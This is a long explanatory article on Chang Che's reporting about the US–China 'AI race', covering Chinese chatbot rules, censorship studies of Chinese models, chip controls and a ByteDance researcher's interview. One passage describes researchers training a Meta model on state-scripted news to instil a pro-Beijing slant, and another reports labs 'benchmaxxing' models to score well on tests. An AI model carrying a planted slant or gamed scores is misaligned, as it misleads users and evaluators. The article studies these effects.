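# How Chang Che reports on US–China AI competition and the idea of an "AI race"

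## Chang Che's work and the claim of a US–China AI race

Chang Che is a journalist and magazine writer who covers China, mostly its society, politics and technology companies. Since 2023 he has written about Chinese artificial intelligence for The New York Times and The Guardian, and has interviewed people who work on it or follow it for Into Asia, a podcast he hosts with the writer Ian Buruma. Over the same years, many American politicians and executives have adopted the AI race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are competing for a lead in AI that one of them will win, with large consequences for power and security. Che has published little that argues directly for or against this narrative, but his reporting covers questions it depends on, such as how good Chinese AI is and how tightly officials in Beijing control the companies that build it.

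### Career

Che is a Tokyo native who grew up in the United States, according to China Books Review. Editor & Publisher's hiring notice, *Chang Che joins The New York Times Asia Team*, lists a degree in comparative literature from Princeton, a master's in political theory from Oxford, and jobs as a mergers consultant, a data analyst at Amazon in Tokyo and a manga translator. He speaks Mandarin and Japanese.

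He then worked at SupChina, a news site about China later renamed The China Project. China Books Review says he was its business and technology editor, while his author page at The China Project lists him as a staff writer. His technology pieces there in 2021 include one on Beijing's crackdown on the ride-hailing company Didi and two on the drone industry, in which about 70,000 smaller firms operate alongside the market leader, DJI. In 2022 he wrote for The Wire China, a business magazine, about Zhongguancun, the Beijing district often called China's Silicon Valley, and profiled the entrepreneur behind a state-backed blockchain network. The Didi and blockchain stories are both about how private technology firms deal with the Chinese state, as was his first AI report for The New York Times.

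The Times hired him in 2022 to cover "the corporate, social and political side of tech in China" from Seoul. He has since left the paper to write for magazines and is working on a book about burnout in China. AI is now a small part of his work. Most episodes of Into Asia cover other subjects, including falling birth rates, the populist right in Japan and Xi Jinping's purge of his generals.

His pieces that bear on AI are these:

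- 24 April: The New York Times' *Chatbots must toe the Party line* (2023), on draft Chinese rules for chatbots.
- 11 May: Che and Liu (2023), in *'De-Americanize'*, on a Chinese chip industry cut off from American tools.
- 14 July: The New York Times' *What Happens When You Ask a Chinese Chatbot About Taiwan?* (2023), a trial of the Chinese chatbot Ernie beside ChatGPT, written with Olivia Wang.
- 16 September: Che (2025), in *‘I have to do it’*, a Guardian profile of Song-Chun Zhu, an AI scientist who left the United States for China.
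- Undated: Into Asia's *Inside China's AI Boom*, an interview with the technology analyst Rui Ma.
- 2025–26: a feature on Chinese robot makers.
- April 2026: Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, an interview with Zhang Chi, a former researcher at the company that owns TikTok.

Some of the race language around Che's work appears in introductions and episode notes that he may not have written. The introductory line on the audio version of the Guardian profile suggests that Zhu "might hold the key to who wins the global AI race", but editors usually write such lines. The note to the Rui Ma episode has similar wording and is unsigned, though Che co-hosts the show. Neither is good evidence of what he thinks about the race.

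### Models, chips and export controls

The AI in most of these pieces is the large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. ChatGPT and Ernie run on such models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a further goal, would be able to do any intellectual task about as well as a capable human. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while others keep their models on their own servers and sell access.

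To train a model, a developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, feeds it text, and corrects the numbers slightly each time the network predicts badly. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, so developers spread it over thousands of specialised chips, many of them from the American company Nvidia. Answering users' questions afterwards also takes chips. A laboratory with more and faster chips can train larger models and try more ideas in a year. Zhang Chi told Che that Google was rumoured to complete a full round of training in three months, and estimated that ByteDance takes about six.

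Very few companies can make the machines that produce the best chips. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) describes the hardest step, lithography, in which a machine prints the circuit by shining ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a coated wafer. The Dutch firm ASML spent 17 years and €6 billion developing the most advanced version of this machine. A government that can influence these few suppliers can slow a rival's whole industry.

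That is the idea behind US export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration introduced the main set in October 2022, including restrictions on equipment able to make chips below 20 nanometres (the figure is a label for a generation of chips, and a smaller number means denser and usually faster chips). ITIF adds that in June 2023 Washington brokered a deal under which the Netherlands would also restrict exports of leading-edge machines. Fortune (2023) reported that by October of that year the US government was tightening the curbs on AI chips again.

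Che and Liu report on how the rules affected Yangtze Memory Technologies, a state-backed company that was planning a huge new factory in central China. Three American equipment suppliers halted shipments and services almost at once. Some employees with US citizenship left because the rules covered people as well as goods. The construction plans fell into disarray.

### Where the race narrative came from

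In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a New Generation AI Development Plan that aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed immediately. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, examines how they interpreted the plan.

Companies began using the Chinese threat to their advantage early on. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so OpenAI could match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, invoked China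 while pressing for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

Companies also used the same argument against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the second Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plans, OpenAI sent a document that mentioned China more than 30 times and cited China in support of every request, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

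This is strong evidence that companies profit from the race narrative and have helped to spread it, but much weaker evidence that the narrative is false. A firm can have a commercial interest in a true claim, and the Transformer article concedes that some advocates are sincere. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two think tanks that appear to have influenced Biden's chip policy.

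That policy rested on a belief, which Transformer says officials formed after ChatGPT's release, that AGI might be close, that it might arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. If so, restricting China's supply of chips was very important. Several of Donald Trump's advisers still spoke of a race, but without these assumptions about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, defined victory to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, selling chips to China can count as winning. Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want America to win, but Nvidia, which would sell the chips, has called export controls "misguided", while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has argued for tighter ones.

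The US and Chinese governments set out their aims in the summer of 2025. In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by stating that the United States is racing for "global dominance". Di, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, counts more than 90 recommendations in the 23-page plan in the essay *China's AI Strategy*. They include fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres and wide adoption of American technology abroad. In late July, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China's domestic programme, the AI+ Initiative, promotes the use of AI across industries. Its most urgent aims are to lift the economy and cope with demographic change, and it does not mention AGI.

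A published plan shows what a government wants others to think it is doing, so the silence on AGI is weaker evidence than it might seem. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI, and China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a line about exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence". According to a CSET translator's note to Zhu's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese writers who use that term usually mean a broadly capable AI, and it suggests a humanlike mind less than "AGI" does in English. The American plan still had effects in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when it came out, and heard a Chinese participant complain that its first line made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails.

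### Four claims inside the narrative

People who speak of an AI race usually claim that there is one contest, that there is a measurable gap between the two sides, that the state directs the Chinese side, and that winning decides national power. Each claim could be true while the others are false, and different evidence bears on each.

Two countries are racing only if they want the same thing, and Di thinks the United States and China do not. He compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's search for immortality, and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs in mines, ports and hospitals. This is the contrast between invention and diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy. Yet Di also urges China to take markets in third countries before American companies can secure them, at a loss if necessary. David Sacks could accept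 most of that description with the two countries' roles reversed. So the argument that the countries are not racing to AGI is fairly good, but they are still rivals over customers and technical standards. Americans are also not the only ones who talk of a race. Zhu, the scientist whom Che profiled, does so in the title of his own essay, at least in CSET's translation, and argues there that the struggle is above all over who controls the narrative.

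Commentators often measure China's lag in months. In the ByteDance interview, Che recalled that American estimates ranged from six months to two years before the Chinese company DeepSeek upset them with its January 2025 model. Such figures mostly come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Developers can tune a model to score well on these without making it equally useful in practice, which Chinese researchers call benchmaxxing. An article in China Leadership Monitor also criticises the preoccupation with which country makes the next breakthrough, arguing that a general-purpose technology affects the economy through widespread adoption. China could trail on frontier models and lead on robots in factories, and no single number would measure both.

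**State direction.** *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a US government study, firmly claims that the state directs Chinese AI. It says that AI is a strategic priority of the Communist Party, that a vice premier oversees the plans, and that party guidance "permeates through academia and private industry". Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, lists state control as one common description of the Chinese approach, alongside "frugal innovation" and "self-reliance", but prefers the terms "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism". Part of the disagreement is over whether "directs" means setting national goals, censoring what chatbots tell the public, or deciding what laboratories research and who gets the chips. China plainly does the first two. The evidence for the third is thinner, and Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing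 power, which a state project to build AGI would need.

**National power.** An essay in The Wire China (2021) said that successful adoption of AI will "determine which countries set the rules for the coming century". A stronger view took hold among Biden's officials, that the first country to reach AGI gains an advantage its rivals can never make up. China's chief economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies shifted power between nations over decades, and countries that used them widely gained as well as those that invented them. We could not tell from the history of electricity whether AI will soon take over the work of improving itself. A lead of a few months in the laboratory could matter a great deal if it does, but matters little if AI is like electricity.

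## The 2023 reports on Beijing's chatbot rules and Baidu's Ernie

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for chatbots and other generative AI. Two weeks later, The New York Times published Che's report on them, *China Says Chatbots Must Toe the Party Line* (2023). ChatGPT had been released five months earlier and was unavailable in China, and companies including Baidu and Alibaba had begun to announce substitutes.

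### The April article and the draft

According to Che, the draft required companies to apply the Communist Party's censorship rules to whatever their systems generated. The output had to reflect "socialist core values" and avoid anything that undermined state power or national unity. It also had to be truthful and respect intellectual property. Companies had to register their algorithms with regulators.

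Che presents the rules mainly as a show of Beijing's resolve to keep "tight regulatory control" over an important technology. He adds that they also serve ordinary purposes, such as protecting privacy and the owners of training data. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy in Beijing, told him that Chinese regulators "move fast and break things." They have no opposition party to argue with, she said, so they can issue a rule and revise it later.

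Chatbots are unpredictable and sometimes make things up. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, said that this sets two of the Communist Party's top goals against each other: "the control of information and leadership in artificial intelligence".

Che's example is ChatYuan, a chatbot app that the engineer Xu Liang released in early February 2023. Users downloaded it more than 10,000 times in the first hour. It gave a bleak account of the Chinese economy and called Russia's war in Ukraine a "war of aggression", and the authorities shut it down within days. Xu began making it more "patriotic" by adding a keyword filter, more human reviewers and a second model to detect "incorrect viewpoints". The app was still offline in late April.

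Che writes that the rules may be "ill timed", because Chinese companies already faced stiffer competition and sanctions on chips. But he recalls that Western critics once expected political control to stunt China's internet companies, which flourished anyway. He leaves open whether its AI companies will do the same.

The translation of the draft in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) supports his summary. The socialist values, the truthfulness and the respect for intellectual property are all in Article 4, and the registration of algorithms is in Article 6. He left out several provisions that would have mattered a lot to a company:

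- Article 5 made providers responsible for everything their systems produced, even when another firm had built its product on top of the model.
- Article 6 required a security assessment by the CAC before a service opened to the public.
- Article 9 required users to give their real identities.
- Article 15 gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a forbidden answer.

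Article 4 also banned content that "may upset economic order", which would have covered ChatYuan's gloomy comments on the economy. But given the three-month period, regulators evidently expected chatbots to produce some banned content and planned to have companies correct them afterwards. The draft's own fines were small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), though companies could also face penalties under older laws.

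Che was right that the rules, read literally, required more control over chatbots than any Chinese company had. Article 7 required providers to "ensure" the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, which is impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. He also reported that analysts expected the CAC to soften the text after hearing from companies, and it did so in less than three months.

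### What the final rules changed

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) replaced the draft in July and took effect on 15 August.

| Matter | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Covers research and development as well as use (Art. 2) | Exempts work that companies and institutes do not offer to the mainland public (Art. 2) |
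| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers take steps to increase accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers ensure its truth and accuracy (Art. 7) | Providers take steps to increase them (Art. 7) |
| Security assessment | Before any public service (Art. 6) | For services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Users' identity | Real names (Art. 9) | A service agreement with registered users (Art. 9) |
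| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain within three months (Art. 15) | Stop it promptly, retrain, and report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws are silent (Art. 20) | None of its own; warnings, then suspension of the service (Art. 21) |

The political demands barely changed. Providers still had to uphold socialist values and keep out separatism and subversion. Officials dropped the clause on economic order but added a ban on harming "the nation's image" and a new Article 20, which provided for technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules. Their concessions mostly concerned accuracy, research and procedure. Some were smaller than they look, because the draft had cited the Cybersecurity Law as the basis for collecting real names, and that law stayed in force.

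### Ernie and ChatGPT side by side

Che's second article appeared in the same week as the final rules. Baidu had said its new model, Ernie 3.5, was slightly weaker overall than OpenAI's GPT-4 but better in Chinese. Che in Seoul and Olivia Wang in Hong Kong put the same nine questions and requests to both chatbots in Chinese for The New York Times, and the article included shortened versions of the answers.

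Four of the questions were politically sensitive. Asked whether the "zero Covid" policy had been a success or a failure, Ernie described the policy at length without judging it. Asked what happened on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, it restarted and suggested a different topic. It denied that Russia had invaded Ukraine and wrote that Vladimir Putin had "conducted a military conflict". Asked about American influence in Taiwan, it replied that the People's Liberation Army was ready for battle and would thwart "external interference".

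ChatGPT described the Tiananmen crackdown and gave an encyclopedia-style summary of American policy and arms sales to Taiwan. It could not answer the questions about zero Covid or Ukraine because its training data ended in September 2021, so the two chatbots could be compared on only two of the four political questions.

On the other requests, where censorship was not an issue, the results were mixed. Ernie, using Baidu's search engine, correctly named Linda Yaccarino as Twitter's chief executive, while ChatGPT named Jack Dorsey, who had left in 2021. Ernie attributed "Let them eat cake" to Louis XV, while ChatGPT traced it to Rousseau's writings and the rumour about Marie Antoinette. When the reporters asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, only ChatGPT gave an almost workable answer. Ernie wrote a proper classical quatrain about The New York Times, which ChatGPT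 failed to do. Ernie also rapped well in Chinese at first, but then mixed up which chatbot it was.

Nine prompts are too few to rank two models. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently the next time. The reporters do not mention repeating any of their prompts. One stacking puzzle is very little evidence for their subheading that Ernie "had worse intuitions about the physical world". The Twitter question mostly compared a chatbot that could search the web with one that could not, because OpenAI had withdrawn its browsing feature on 3 July.

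The restart on 4 June is better evidence, because one instance is enough to show that Ernie had some kind of block. The block was probably a filter outside the model. Mind Matters' *China's Chatbot Toes the Party Line*, a response to the test, describes such a filter at the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360. Software checks the user's message for sensitive words and ends the chat if it finds any. Otherwise the model writes a reply, which goes through the same check before the user sees it. Qihoo 360 updated its list of words every ten minutes. The answer on Taiwan must have had a different cause, since Ernie did reply, in the language of official statements. Its training text or later adjustments to the model could explain that, but Baidu had published no details of either.

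Che and Wang use the language of a race in the article, calling Baidu the first major foreign contender "in the A.I. race" and joking about a rap battle "for A.I. dominance". These phrases count for more than a headline because they are in the bylined text. But they are passing descriptions of companies competing over products, and the reporters do not argue that either country will win or that much depends on it. Sheehan, who is also cited in this article, does not simply divide chatbots into free and censored. He said companies everywhere try to stop their models from giving answers that people in their country find dangerous or offensive, but in China the government sets the limits and punishes violations more harshly.

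### Control and growth since 2023

Sheehan returned to the tension between control and leadership in a paper with Singer. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese policy swings between the two. Leaders loosen the rules to help companies grow when they think China is behind, and tighten them when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, there was heavy investment and little regulation. The government then cracked down on technology companies, at a time when Chinese firms led the world in facial recognition and the economy seemed able to bear it. ChatGPT ended the leaders' confidence in late 2022, just as growth slumped and the United States restricted chip exports.

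In this account, the July 2023 changes were part of the loosening. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments to the April draft, and Baidu lobbied quietly. China's economic planning agency was the second of seven bodies to sign the final text, after the CAC, and signing early is a sign of influence in Chinese bureaucracy. Officials also put off a general AI law.

The April draft does not fit the theory well. The CAC wrote it after ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, when the theory would predict leniency. Singer and Sheehan explain this by saying that the regulator followed its established habits until others objected. That is plausible, but it means that "the Chinese state" was not following one plan, and that the swing between control and growth was partly a dispute among agencies and companies. The pattern is also based on only a few shifts since 2017. Sheehan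 was Che's source in both 2023 articles, so Sheehan's later paper develops the argument but does not independently support it.

Singer and Sheehan give reasons to think the tension has eased. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a slip about Tiananmen threatens the party much less than a viral post would. The CAC has also audited how companies' models answer sensitive questions and seems more confident that the companies can control them. It registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, though some of that rise must be because more companies had services to register.

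DeepSeek's success in January 2025 then restored confidence while the economy stayed weak, so the two factors that had guided policy now favored opposite policies. Early signs suggested more control, including compulsory labels on AI-generated content. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports, a restriction meant to protect secrets rather than to censor chatbots.

### How heavily Chinese models censor

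The evidence that Chinese models are censored is now very strong. People who see censorship as a Chinese weakness in the AI race often conflate this with a separate claim, that censorship keeps the models behind.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu ran a much larger version of Che and Wang's political test. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baidu's Ernie refused about 32% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, BaiChuan 60% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese weapons scientist. Pan and Xu also found that when Ernie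 suggested changing the topic, the conversation was wiped from the user's history.

Weaker technology or different training data might explain such results, so Pan and Xu ran two checks. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. When asked in English, the Chinese models refused somewhat less often, but still far more often than the American ones. These findings suggest deliberate restriction, although the study cannot prove that the rules caused it. ChatGLM refused the least of the four. It was released before the Interim Measures took effect, but its origin at a university could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu's supplement shows that refusals were most common on questions about democratic movements and rare on questions about leaders and policies.

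Refusals have since become a poorer measure. Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions to current models for *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the evaluation company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still refuses often, but other recent Chinese models rarely do, and frequently endorse official positions instead. Their answers vary, though, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

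Results can also depend on the language. In November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that its Chinese answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points, compared with 7% for its English answers. By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts and found nearly identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The findings may differ because finished chatbots have filters that downloaded models lack.

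American models also lean towards Beijing when people use them in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, reports on a Nature study in which researchers asked American models the same political questions in English and Chinese. Claude Opus's Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions 88% of the time, and GPT-4o's 84%. The researchers also trained one of Meta's models on 6,400 state-scripted news items, after which it gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time. A model can therefore pick up a pro-Beijing slant from Chinese text without any order from the CAC, so a slant is weaker evidence of censorship than a refusal to answer.

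### Whether censorship keeps them behind

Censorship could hold a laboratory back in several ways. DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* collects expert reactions to the April draft. In it, Helen Toner of CSET, who also sat on OpenAI's board at the time, expected the demands on training data to make it hard for Chinese groups to assemble datasets large enough to keep pace. The analyst Paul Triolo warned in the same collection that heavy guardrails could make chatbots predictable and dull. Compliance also takes up staff, as Xu Liang found with ChatYuan.

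Toner was forecasting the effects of a draft that officials then relaxed, so events never fairly tested her prediction. But Chinese developers did find enough data to build strong models. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out, it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had seen, and in Chinese it was about as censored as the most censored Chinese model. DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that impressed the world, also appears more censored than V3, the general model that contributed to its training. For *R1dacted* (2025), researchers collected 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and tried them on V3, which censored about 13% of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose the prompts for R1's refusals.

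Censorship also damages some answers outside Chinese politics. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes an experiment with sensitive questions about other countries, including questions on human rights and ethnic minorities. Kimi switched to party messaging in about one in three answers and DeepSeek in about one in four. DeepSeek also refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao. Such censorship is a serious defect for anyone who wants a research assistant on world politics, but foreign businesses still use Chinese models. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports over three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen, whose users include Airbnb and Uber.

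Chinese models do trail American ones, but the pattern of their weaknesses differs from what censorship would be expected to produce. In the spring of 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. On one mathematics test, the Chinese model scored 97% against 100% for GPT-5.5. It did much worse at abstract visual puzzles (46% against 79%) and at rewriting software in another programming language (44% against 78%). In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. Party censors have no obvious interest in puzzles or code. A shortage of advanced chips would affect this kind of work,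 and seems to us a likelier cause.

Censorship could still hold Chinese AI back indirectly, because money a laboratory spends on compliance can't go to other work. No uncensored Chinese AI industry exists for comparison, but one could at least test an open-weight model before and after someone removes its censorship. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes two companies that now publish modified versions of Qwen. One of them, Hirundo, reported that Qwen3-Coder writes safer or less safe code depending on which client the developer's instructions mention. Hirundo has an interest in finding such flaws, but if outside researchers confirm the result, it would show that bias can affect ordinary technical work. A before-and-after comparison would still miss anything a company lost earlier by filtering the training data or holding back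 a release.

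## Reporting of 2025 and 2026 on a returning scientist, robot makers and a ByteDance researcher

By 2025 Che had shifted from reporting on what Beijing lets chatbots write to reporting on the people who build Chinese AI. The Guardian published his profile of the scientist Song-Chun Zhu in September 2025 and his report on Chinese robot makers in March 2026. In April 2026 he interviewed Zhang Chi for Into Asia. Zhang, a former student of Zhu's, had just left ByteDance. This section's account of the two Guardian features is second-hand, based mostly on what Che and Zhang said about their subjects in the interview.

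### Song-Chun Zhu's return to China

Che told listeners that Zhu worked on the early data-driven approach behind today's large language models and is now well known for opposing the scaling hypothesis, the idea that more computing power will keep making models more intelligent. Zhu doubts that scaling will lead to AGI. Around 2020, he moved back to China to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI).

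Zhang followed him there. Before ChatGPT, he said, BIGAI had six divisions, including computer vision, language and robotics, and each tried to apply Zhu's theory to its own field. Staff thought at first that ChatGPT wouldn't help with reasoning or robots, but within a few years every team was building on transformers, the type of network inside ChatGPT. Zhang still thinks Zhu is partly right, but he called scaling "the only method that works across this entire field". His account is evidence against the idea that China has a separate route to AGI in reserve, which Zhu's career might suggest.

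Zhu's move is also unusual. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, and 87 of them were still at US institutions in 2025, so his return is poor evidence that such researchers are generally moving back to China. But the figure leaves out people who were too junior to count as leading researchers in 2019, such as Zhang, then a doctoral student in Los Angeles, who went back to Beijing in 2021. A fuller count of China's talent would include them, as well as researchers who never left.

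### Zhang Chi's year at ByteDance

In early 2025, Zhang joined Seed, the ByteDance division behind Doubao, China's most-used chatbot. Seed had been trying to match OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in December 2024 it believed it had, though only "by their own standard", as Zhang put it. Then DeepSeek released its reasoning model, and the whole department rushed to build one too. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

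Zhang's team trained models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The team aimed for a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but reached silver standard, while Google's Gemini won gold. Zhang thought that managers wanted the medal mainly for publicity. Afterwards they expected the team to help improve ByteDance's main models, and he got bored. As an engineer in a small research group, he was not directly involved in some of what he describes.

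Che asked whether managers met every morning to tell researchers that they had to beat OpenAI. Zhang described a much gentler routine, in which people arrived at about 10:30, napped for up to two hours after midday and left at around 9:30 in the evening, with one group meeting a week. The pressure came from benchmarks. Each team leader was responsible for particular ones, and a poor score could hurt a researcher's evaluation. Keeping up with the Americans was enough. As a result, Zhang said, "everyone is basically benchmaxxing", and the scores did not carry over to real use. Friends at other Chinese companies told him they were doing much the same.

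### Why Zhang thinks the gap is widening

Che told Zhang he had heard that Chinese models are good at catching up but have produced few new ideas. Zhang agreed about the lack of new ideas but did not accept that the models were catching up. "I guess the gap is getting larger, very sadly," he said.

The main reason he gave is speed. A round of training takes six months at ByteDance and is rumoured to take three at Google. A laboratory learns from each round what to change in the next, so one that completes four a year should improve faster than one that completes two. Zhang attributed the difference to engineering and scale rather than ingenuity. Google has more researchers and more chips, and when he was an intern there he found its internal software far smoother than ByteDance's.

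ByteDance mostly used Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and had some H100s, a better chip, from before the ban. The fastest chips went to the teams for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and post-training, which refines it. Money does not seem to be the main obstacle, since Caixin Global (2026) reported that ByteDance had budgeted nearly 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for AI in 2026, over half of it for chips.

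Zhang also thought Chinese labs had worse data. People bring important work to Claude, GPT and Gemini, and their reactions help the American companies improve the models, which attracts more such users. Chinese models started out weaker, so they get less of this feedback. Many Chinese companies make up for it with distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In Zhang's example, a company that needs a long, correct solution to a mathematics problem can pay an expert to write it or, much more quickly and cheaply, copy Claude's answer. But a company that relies on copying puts off building its own supply of good data. Zhang said he could not be "too explicit" about how companies got their data so fast, but he mentioned the many distillation attempts that Anthropic had recently reported. He also said that "we", which could mean ByteDance or Chinese labs in general,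 had spent too much time on distillation.

He noticed the difference most in coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were so useful to him that he wondered whether he still needed doctoral students, while Chinese models were no use for the same jobs. A colleague had adapted Claude Code after its source code leaked, but Zhang said the program matters much less than the model it calls. Che asked whether Claude Code would help build ByteDance's future models. Zhang expected so, since the company's international divisions can use Cursor, a coding tool that gives access to Claude. This reliance helps Chinese labs keep up for now, but makes them vulnerable if American companies cut off access.

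Che asked whether the government pushed ByteDance's research in a particular direction. "We didn't face that challenge," Zhang said. He called ByteDance a fully commercial company that "definitely receives some pressure from the government", but whose main aim was to catch up. His account is useful first-hand evidence against the idea that officials decide what Chinese laboratories research, but it is not conclusive. An engineer on the mathematics team might never hear what officials ask of executives, and Zhang now works at a state university, which gives him a reason to be careful.

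Che also asked Zhang about reports that the government was pressing companies to use domestic chips. Zhang said Seed had some, but teams in a hurry did not train on them because it was hard to get full use out of them. If there was such pressure, Seed's researchers evidently could ignore it.

### Che's questions

Che takes parts of the AI race narrative for granted in his questions. He asks how far behind China is, whether success meant beating Gemini, OpenAI and Claude, and who will have the "DeepSeek moment" in robotics. He sometimes supplies the explanation himself. He calls the feedback loop "a first-mover advantage", and when he asks why the gap is widening, he says before Zhang can answer that he is sure chip sanctions are one cause. He never asks what either country would gain from being ahead, so the interview contains almost nothing on whether a lead in AI decides national power.

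He was more sceptical of Zhang's central claim. He recalled that a year earlier people had put China only months behind, and said of the new pessimism, "maybe that's just you", though he had heard it from others too. Later he asked whether other people building models in China agreed. Zhang said that his students and colleagues would, but that the heads of newly listed companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax would say they were catching up. Neither group is neutral, since the executives have investors to please and Zhang's circle may share his enthusiasm for American coding tools.

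Che also mentioned a possible counterexample to Zhang's low opinion of domestic chips, DeepSeek's next model, which was reportedly being built on Huawei chips. Zhang had read that DeepSeek would run the model partly on those chips, but was not sure. Che did not ask where the rumour about Google's three months came from, or whether Seed itself had distilled American models. He asked how many of ByteDance's leaders believe scaling will lead to AGI, but Zhang answered with his own opinion, that it won't. That leaves open whether ByteDance is racing towards AGI or just trying to build a competitive product.

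According to Into Asia's short description, the Rui Ma episode covers Shanghai's World AI Conference, the city's start-up incubators and China's position in the "global AI race". The description does not include Ma's conclusions, so it doesn't help in judging Zhang's.

### Evidence on the gap since April 2026

Measurements of the gap differ, partly because they use different units. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and converts differences into time. It found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

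Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. In the month of the interview, Caixin Global (2026) reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart in Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Small percentages can be misleading, because two models that score 97 and 100 on an easy test may be very far apart on a hard one.

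When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it used a method that avoids this problem. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and models the chance of success as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The abilities and difficulties are chosen to best fit the results. A hard task can therefore separate two models that both do well on easy ones. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on the resulting scale and DeepSeek 800, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly 13 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

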